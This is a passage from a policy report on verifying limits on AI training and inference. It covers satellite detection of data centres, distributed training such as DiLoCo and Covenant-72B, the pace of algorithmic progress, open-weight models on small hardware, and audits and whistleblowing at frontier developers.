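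Some of the agencies' tools are also better for checking a suspected site than for searching a whole country. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals must be near the building. Intercepting internet traffic may reveal little, because the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the data centre. Informers may be more useful, though a small site employs fewer people who could talk. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a site missing from the chip records. They suggest combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites.

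Outsiders would need to be able to check an agency's findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model privately, and that Epoch AI publishes its method but gives little detail on how to interpret the images. A shared public method would help a government that learned of a secret data centre from a spy. The government could show other states a commercial photograph of the site's cooling towers without exposing the spy, provided the site was large enough to have them.

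## How much concentrated computing power training still needs

Satellites and chip registers work best against training runs that need thousands of AI chips in one place. That could change if engineers learned to train one model across many smaller sites, or if better methods let a small site do what once took a large one. Both are happening, but better methods have had a much larger effect so far.

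### Why training needs fast links

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting text, measuring its error and adjusting its weights. Each adjustment is called a step. The chips work out the adjustment, known as the gradient, by passing text forward through the model's layers and then tracing the error back from the last layer to the first. Toth and Oprisa (2026) point out in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* that the adjustment to an early layer depends on calculations in every later one. This means that no part of the model can learn by itself in ordinary training.

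Developers split a large model among several chips, which exchange partial results many times in every step. To save time, developers also train many copies of the model at once on different text. After each step, the copies average their gradients so they stay identical. A slow chip delays all the others, and a broken one can stop the whole run.

Averaging takes a lot of communication. For a model with 72 billion weights, the gradient is a list of 72 billion numbers, or 288 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sending it over a one-gigabit internet connection would take 38 minutes. Over 110,000 steps, these transfers alone would take eight years. Links inside a data centre are hundreds or thousands of times faster, which is the main technical reason for putting the chips in one building.

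### Sharing updates less often

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site has its own copy of the model and trains it for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved:

average change = average over all sites of (shared weights before − site's weights after H steps)

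new shared weights = old shared weights − step size × average change

If one weight starts at 10 and two sites move it to 8 and 9, the average decrease is 1.5, so with a step size of 1 the new shared value is 8.5. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which its creators found much better than plain averaging. Because the sites communicate once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H.

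DiLoCo still sent the whole model at once, so the sites needed a fast connection for short periods and almost none the rest of the time. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, spread out the traffic by sending different parts of the model at different steps, and let the sites continue training while the data travelled. But every site was still limited to the pace of the slowest.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) removed that requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own speed and sends pieces of its model to a central program. The program waits for a minimum number of groups, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. A group that breaks down can catch up later.

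The team aimed to make training more reliable. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In a simulation of that size, ordinary training spent 40% of its time on useful work, even when the system could reconfigure around broken chips. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%. In tests on thousands of real chips, the team's models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The evidence on model quality therefore comes from far smaller systems than the evidence on reliability.

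This research gives the largest developers a commercial reason to connect their chips less tightly. It doesn't remove the need for large clusters, because each of the 16 groups in the simulation would have had 150,000 chips.

### The largest run over the internet

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) went further in *Covenant-72B*, training a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections with unvetted participants. The model learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In March 2026 they described the run as the largest of its kind in both model size and compute.

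Each participant trained its copy for 30 steps and then compressed the changes. The software split them into blocks of up to 4,096 numbers, kept the 64 largest in each block and rounded those to two bits. It added most of what it had left out to the next round's changes, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. This shrank each update more than 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Since participants sent an update only once every 30 steps, each sent roughly 4,400 times less data than if it had sent the full gradient at every step.

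Because anyone could join, a validator program tested whether updates improved the model and penalised participants who seemed to be copying others. Honest participants earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Fewer people took part than planned, so the team had to extend the schedule. The run was also partly centralised, since the updates passed through one cloud company's storage.

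The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier internet runs and two models from conventional data centres. The compute figures use a standard approximation, 6 × weights × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and guessing scores 25%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage.

| Model | Where it was trained | Weights | Tokens | Approximate compute | MMLU | HellaSwag |
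|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.5% | 82.9% |
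| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with a little over half the compute. This doesn't prove that training over the internet preserves quality, because the models learned from different text. Covenant-72B also finished on a selected mix that included instructions, code and mathematics, which can raise test scores regardless of how the chips communicate. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, but report that in small experiments on identical data, their method scored better than ordinary training on some of the same tests.

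Covenant-72B still used far less computing power in training than the leading models. Its training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of what DeepSeek-V3 used and about one two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. That is below even the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Lidin and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs can scale to the largest training tasks, but nobody has published a run that tests this.

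Covenant-72B also trained on data-centre chips. The team expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are more powerful than the H100. The run spread training across more owners and places, but the hardware still came from the same concentrated supply chain.

The biggest developers are still building bigger sites. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is about 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the world's total stock of AI chips grew in 2025. Barnett concludes that limits on training would need additional monitoring or restrictions if distributed methods became good enough to produce catastrophically dangerous models.

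### Why the same ability takes less compute each year

A small site could also train a dangerous model if the model needed less computing power. Epoch AI defines progress in AI software as better algorithms and data, which let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Verification researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. One example is the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

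Researchers disagree widely about how fast the computing power needed to train a given model falls, and Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If training a model takes 9,000 chips today, training it next year in a run of the same length would take 3,000 chips at the lowest estimate and 150 at the highest.

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. The 3-fold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into a single scale of ability and estimated the rate at about 6-fold.

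The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. It tracks the most efficient models at each level of ability and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This measures how quickly others can catch up with a level that someone has already reached.

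A catch-up rate will look high if the first model to reach a level of capability used far more compute than it needed, as may happen when a developer has plenty of chips. The next developer's saving then reflects that waste as well as any new discovery. But a verifier wants to know how little compute a latecomer needs, so the high estimates deserve attention even if they exaggerate how fast the science is advancing.

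At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the core learning method have probably raised the compute efficiency of training less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes other sources of progress, such as better training data, so it is not directly comparable with the larger figures.

### From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer first reaches some dangerous ability with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute required falls r-fold every year, the time until 10^24 FLOP is enough is

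years = log(100) / log(r)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2 years 1 month | 4 years 2 months |
| 6-fold | 1 year 3 months | 2 years 7 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1 year 1 month |

Satellites should find the site of a 90-day training run at 10^26 FLOP but may well miss one at 10^25. A verifier who relies on satellite images therefore has between seven months and about two years before a run that produces the same ability as the larger one could escape notice.

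Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans efficiency research. Without that ban, its limits would have to fall by about two-thirds a year if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, by 94% at 16-fold and by 98% at 60-fold. No international body is likely to renegotiate limits that quickly, so under the high estimates the treaty depends on the research ban.

The table assumes that the rate stays the same as runs get smaller, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one method cuts the compute needed 4-fold at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10^20. Savings measured on a giant run may therefore be lower on smaller runs, and the fall to 10^24 could take longer than the table indicates. Anyone training on a handful of ordinary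 computers would benefit least from such methods.

### Leading models below 10^26 FLOP

Some leading models already use less compute than many people had assumed, according to Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Kaplan, said that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records for ability (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He was discussing limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He attributed the models' low compute use to rapid algorithmic progress.

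机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, adds that many of the models used far less than 10^26. It also says Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding that amount.

This is awkward for laws that use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do. It is worse for treaties with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, like those proposed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 could have used ten times as much compute without exceeding that limit.

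Earlier advice mostly favored raising thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected that a threshold would cover a large number of models unless it was raised over time. Anthropic, by contrast, has called since June 2026 for large developers' obligations to start at 10^25 FLOP.

These positions can all be reasonable because a threshold can serve two purposes, and a single number can't serve both for long. A threshold meant to pick out the few largest models has to rise as developers buy more chips, while one meant to catch every model above a certain level of ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

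Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. Vladimir Nesov argued that the strongest may still have used more, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. He guesses that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's next, larger model may take 1.5 × 10^27. He also guesses that methods developed since Fable 5's pretraining would cut the compute needed for an equally capable model to about 10^26.

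Anthropic has not published these figures. If Nesov is right, Fable 5's level of ability is at the table's starting point now, and it would come within reach of a 10^24 FLOP run sometime between January 2028 and early 2031. Whether that should worry a verifier depends on what a model at that level can do, which can't be determined from compute alone.

### The computing power behind the final run

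The main counterargument is that a final training run uses only a small part of the compute behind a leading model. Developers also need compute for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 H100s, less than 3% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served customers, so we can't infer from the total how much went into research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, which would help show the share used for research.

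Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the case that research compute matters a great deal. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that as AI made its researchers faster, Anthropic had good reason to give them more chips for testing their ideas. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, and he thinks the result favours rules that restrict research compute. He illustrates the argument with an existing model in which

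software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, cutting research compute to a tenth while keeping the same researchers would slow progress to about 35% of its former speed. If that applied to the whole field, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, which takes about two and a half years at the 6-fold rate, would take about seven. The exact exponents are uncertain, but Tadepalli says his main result does not depend on them.

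Research compute is also becoming more concentrated among a few developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, but Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may use a much larger share within a few years. A verifier could therefore still have a few very large research programmes to watch, even if each final training run became small.

Discovering efficient training methods takes a large research programme, but once a method is public, a latecomer needs only enough chips for its own training run. Such runs are shrinking relative to the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That would be enough for about 60 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time.

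The forum discussion of Kaplan's statement raised the same difficulty for Plan A, a proposal that would make developers publish their algorithmic advances while monitors watched every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters than its designers assumed can use these advances, publishing them would help people whom the monitors can't see. Limiting research compute would slow the development of new methods, but people could still use the ones already published.

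## Running trained models on small and ordinary hardware

A published model is even harder to contain than a published training method, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

### Why a few chips are enough

Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it reads or writes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released as an open-weight model in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. It uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, according to 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*. Writing an answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes

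2 × 104 × 10^9 × 10^4 ≈ 2 × 10^15 FLOP

An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed could do the arithmetic for one such answer in about five seconds. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes as much arithmetic as five billion of these answers and needs thousands of chips to finish within a few months.

Memory is the harder requirement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* explains that the model has 896 parts called experts, of which 16 work on each token. The next token may need a different 16, so all 896 have to stay in memory that the chips can read quickly. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) reports that the weights take up 1.56 terabytes and that Moonshot advises running them on 64 or more AI chips. The model can also run on fewer chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide for a widely used program that runs models, gives one setup with two servers of Nvidia H200 chips, which normally means 16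 chips, and another that splits the model across eight chips.

The 16-chip threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has a gap because it is based on computing power and ignores memory. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Sixteen H100s hold 1.28 terabytes, too little to run Kimi K3, but sixteen H200s hold 2.26 terabytes, which is enough. The draft would let anyone own either cluster without declaring it. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters to hinder distributed training. A one-terabyte cap would also prevent those clusters from running Kimi K3, until someone compressed it further.

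Home computers fall far short of this. 爱范儿 calculates that just holding Kimi K3's weights would take at least 25 Mac minis, each with the maximum 64 gigabytes of memory, and the links between them would be too slow for comfortable use. The weights could instead stay on a disk, but the computer would then have to read up to 58 gigabytes for each token. That takes about six seconds on a fast consumer drive, so a 10,000-token answer would take around 16 hours.

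The best open models are also getting bigger. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, had 671 billion weights (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026). Kimi K3 is about four times that size. Even in 2025, most people who said they ran R1 at home were running much smaller models that DeepSeek had released with it. Moonshot published no small versions of Kimi K3.

### How far ordinary computers trail

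In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open models small enough to run on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models matched the performance the best closed models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the lag in real work may be longer.

The same data show how much an old card can gain from newer models. In September 2024, a model with about 32 billion weights scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Ten months later, another model of almost the same size scored 74%, about the same as OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

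The 2026 measurements cover open models of any size. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar comparison.

| Models compared with the closed frontier | Date | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that fit on one gaming card | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |
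| Best open models, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open models, cyber ability | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Best open model, cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI had earlier measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months, so by its tests open models are catching up. Epoch AI's figure for the gap in general ability grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, though it was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out. Kimi K3 came closer on general tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it scored 57.1 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Claude Fable 5 had scored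 60 in June.

All these lags come from a period when training was unrestricted. A home computer can run a model as good as last year's best only because somebody has trained a new small model, and a treaty could forbid that training. Training a model with 32 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 10^13, or about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP would rule this out, but a limit of 10^25 would allow it.

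Prices are falling even faster than the lags suggest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest when an ability is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

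When the price of using a model falls, the hardware it needs may not fall by the same factor. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. A company also shares each chip among many customers, which the owner of a private copy can't do. For long and difficult tasks, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a rougher estimate of a 5-fold to 10-fold decline each year. It adds that the decline might slow because models probably have a minimum useful size.

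### Before and after a dangerous model exists

Barnett, who works at the institute that published the draft treaty, argues that governments can restrain AI only if they act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. His term covers any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either.

Until such a model exists, a treaty can limit training and let everyone keep using the models they have. Once one exists, monitors would have to govern inference too, either by detecting forbidden jobs on chips that run models or by verifying that those chips run only approved models. These controls would have to cover even clusters of just a few chips and last as long as any copy of the model existed.

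Deleting a trained model would not reassure a rival, since nobody can prove that no copy remains. Tamper-proof logs would not prove it either, because someone might recover the weights from a chip's physical side effects, such as its power use. Barnett points out that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. If surveillance began only after training, the weights might already have been stolen.

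Barnett sorts 15 developments that would make restraint harder by how easily governments could reverse them.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Cheats defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse verification; nobody deters or punishes violations |
| Difficult | Existing chips become untraceable; new chip production becomes untraceable; distributed training works well; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics shifts |
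| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods appear, including longer reasoning; someone develops a dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can operate and spread without people |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements. Barnett gives no cost or time for reversing anything, and the ratings do not always match the text. Barnett writes that widespread proliferation of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible", but rates it in the table as difficult to reverse. "Difficult" seems closer to the truth, because chips wear out, need electricity and can't copy themselves.

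The rating for developing a dangerous model is harder to accept because it is the same as the rating for releasing one, although Barnett himself says that release makes restraint even harder. When a model exists only in one company's data centres, a limited number of people work around it, and inspectors could watch the buildings. They could never certify that no copy had left, but a government might tolerate that doubt about a rival for years, as governments do with nuclear material. After thousands of downloads, it would be certain that copies had spread.

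The danger from an open-weight model can fade even while copies of it remain available. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Each such attack loses most of its value once people update their browsers. This is less reassuring for biological threats, because nobody can send out an update that makes people immune.

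Barnett's central claim holds despite these objections. The order of events matters because a training limit can still prevent a new model from being trained, but none of the published designs can recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Harms that need one copy and harms that need many

The Firefox attacks cost roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with a private copy of the model and a few suitable chips could attempt the same work without a company seeing it. Someone seeking advice on making a biological weapon also needs only one copy, because a single person can ask the questions and the hard physical work happens in a laboratory. Once the weights are public, monitoring large data centres does almost nothing to prevent harms like these.

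Other harms depend on running many copies of a model at once, such as monitoring a whole population, deceiving millions of people individually or attacking thousands of organisations in the same week. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that, using cheap models, the world could soon run at most about 2 billion AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). If those agents were spread evenly across the 60 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026, each H100-equivalent would run about 33 of them. A hidden cluster of 16 would then run about 500, enough to trouble a company or a town but too few to monitor a country.

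Counting chips in H100-equivalents may increasingly understate the capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Memory and the links between chips also affect how many agents a cluster can run.

Automated AI research falls in between. It worries Barnett most, because a model that can do research could improve algorithms through inference alone. A few hundred agents on a hidden cluster could produce ideas, but they would also need chips to test those ideas. If Tadepalli is right about the value of research compute, a small cluster would slow their research considerably.

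Longer reasoning also raises the hardware requirement. Models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better with more. Running Kimi K3 through Artificial Analysis's tests cost about $2,437, at $15 per million tokens written. If all of that paid for written tokens, the model wrote about 160 million, which would take almost two months at its measured speed of 33 tokens per second. A server can finish sooner by working on many questions at once, but someone with little hardware has to wait. Barnett accepts that dangerous amounts of reasoning may be possible only on large clusters that monitors already cover. That protection lasts only while the price of reasoning stays high, and in Epoch AI's example, a task that first costs $50,000 could cost $500 two years later.

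Large-scale users without their own chips have to rent them from cloud providers. Ansari rates the use of cloud billing data as possible today, since providers already log chip type, hours used, power and network traffic. These records can reveal a customer who rents thousands of chips, but they don't show what a customer's private model produces on two rented servers. A customer can also split a large job among several providers.

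A company that hosts a model can see its users' questions and block their accounts. Nobody has that control over downloaded weights, which is why The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes open models' safeguards as easy to bypass. The last good time to check an open model is therefore before its weights are published. Yet The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk have so far left out open models.

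### What a consumer device could prove

Ordinary computers might be able to give a verifier evidence about their own software. Most recent PCs and phones have a security chip or a protected part of the processor that supports remote attestation. As the device starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of system software, and the security hardware signs the result with a secret key that the owner can't easily extract. The verifier can check the signature remotely to confirm that a genuine device started with approved software.

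If the approved software allowed only approved programs to run, as on a games console, the signed record would be useful evidence. A ministry could use it to show that its office computers were not set up to run forbidden models. On an ordinary PC, however, the owner can install anything, and the record covers only how the machine started, not what its graphics card did afterwards.

A computer could check each file's hash against a list of banned models, but this would not help much because changing a single weight changes the hash. Recognising AI work from the chip's activity is more promising. Ansari cites programs that identified AI training with 95% accuracy on cooperative systems, but nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to hide. These programs also don't distinguish harmful uses of a model from harmless ones, because a model uses a chip in much the same way whether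 it is explaining a vaccine or a weapon.

Nvidia tried a simpler version of this in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that were supposed to recognise cryptocurrency mining and slow it down. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one card, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass the limit completely. Mining is far easier to recognise than a forbidden use of a language model because it is one repetitive calculation.

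Future cards could carry a meter that counts operations and stops the chip when a paid or licensed allowance runs out. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 tiny security blocks that would take up less than 1% of an H100, so chip space is not an obstacle. But on a gaming card, any allowance large enough for games would also leave plenty for running a model. Three hours of play at 5 × 10^13 operations per second uses as much arithmetic as more than 800 answers of 10,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights.

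None of this covers a computer that stays offline. A verifier who receives no report can't tell whether the machine is broken, in storage or running a forbidden model.

Hardware already sold is the least promising case. The H100 has counters that track its operations, memory use and data traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for monitoring someone determined to cheat, because firmware can access them and their designers intended them for finding faults. Only a software update could add new monitoring to gaming cards in people's homes, and the owners could refuse it. A card bought in 2025 can therefore keep running better models without being monitored for as long as it works.

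## Checks that rely on a few large developers

A verifier who cannot monitor ordinary computers can still question the companies that train the strongest models. These companies keep records, employ people who might report a breach, and have revenue, so a government can fine them. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that work this way, and outside evaluators have begun to examine developers' internal operations.

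### Who the laws cover

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or has started to. It places the most duties on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliated companies. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

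| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for new general-purpose models |
| Compute test | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties |
| Revenue test | More than $500 million for the fullest duties | More than $500 million | None |
| What developers publish | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework | A summary of the training data |
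| What they send to officials | Serious incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from models used internally | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Notice of the model within two weeks; serious incidents; technical documents on request |

Developers have two weeks to notify the EU once they know that a model will pass the threshold, so the notice can arrive before the model exists. California does not require such notice of a training run. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, including its source code, and test it, while California and New York rely mostly on what companies choose to write down.

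The revenue test exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties if they have few sales, even if they have raised billions from investors. The compute test has a bigger gap. If most of 2026's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, as Kaplan says, SB 53 did not require a report on each of them. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, when companies were turning to longer reasoning instead. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but not the compute a finished model uses to reason.

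### METR inside Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about its own risks several times in 2026, under different terms. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic redact or veto it, though Anthropic did neither.

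The most thorough check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of two falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

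Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted evidence, but it could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress or details of its forecasts. Competing companies face the same disclosure problem as rival states. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

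Even so, the public learned things that Anthropic had not published. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic said it was plausible that the factor was already above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. When estimates are this uncertain, a company that reports on itself can choose the interpretation that suits it without being dishonest.

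METR took no payment for the work, but it acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, and that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Unlike a weapons inspector, who has a treaty right to return, METR needs another invitation.

### Auditing how companies use their compute

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers publish measurements of how much of their research is done by AI, how they divide their compute, and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They would work inside the company, monitor these figures and report incidents.

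In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies slow down by moving chips from research to serving customers, and they work out how an auditor could check the split. In their example, the share of a company's compute used to improve capabilities falls from 66% to 20%.

The company would log every job, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip and, for research jobs, the code, the data and the person responsible. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, watching for misuse and improving capabilities. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest including the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53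 requires, and later in financial filings, where a false statement would carry more serious penalties.

If 10% of the compute in the sampled category really went to capabilities work, a random sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. At 1%, the chance falls to 26%. Someone would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

Dean and Larsen say this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. A company could run experiments on outside chips that never appear in the log, or describe capabilities research as something else. They argue that further measures would let auditors hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is the designers' own estimate, and nobody has tried the scheme on a company trying to defeat it.

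With an error of 6%, the audit could show that a company had cut its research by more than half, but not that it had trained no forbidden model. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, for OpenAI at the end of 2025 it would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do three 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each at the same time.

### Employees who report

An audit can also fail because executives lie to the auditor, or because staff hide work from the executives. Employees are in the best position to expose either. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Frontier developers can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer in another role who noticed unlogged chips would probably have to rely on general employment law. New York also relies on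 its general labour law to protect whistleblowers, while the EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

Whistleblowing is more likely to work when many people know the secret. If each of them independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99% when 1,000 people know, but only about 5% when ten do. Real colleagues influence one another, so the exact numbers mean little, but a small team is clearly much less likely to expose cheating.

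### Limits based on loss

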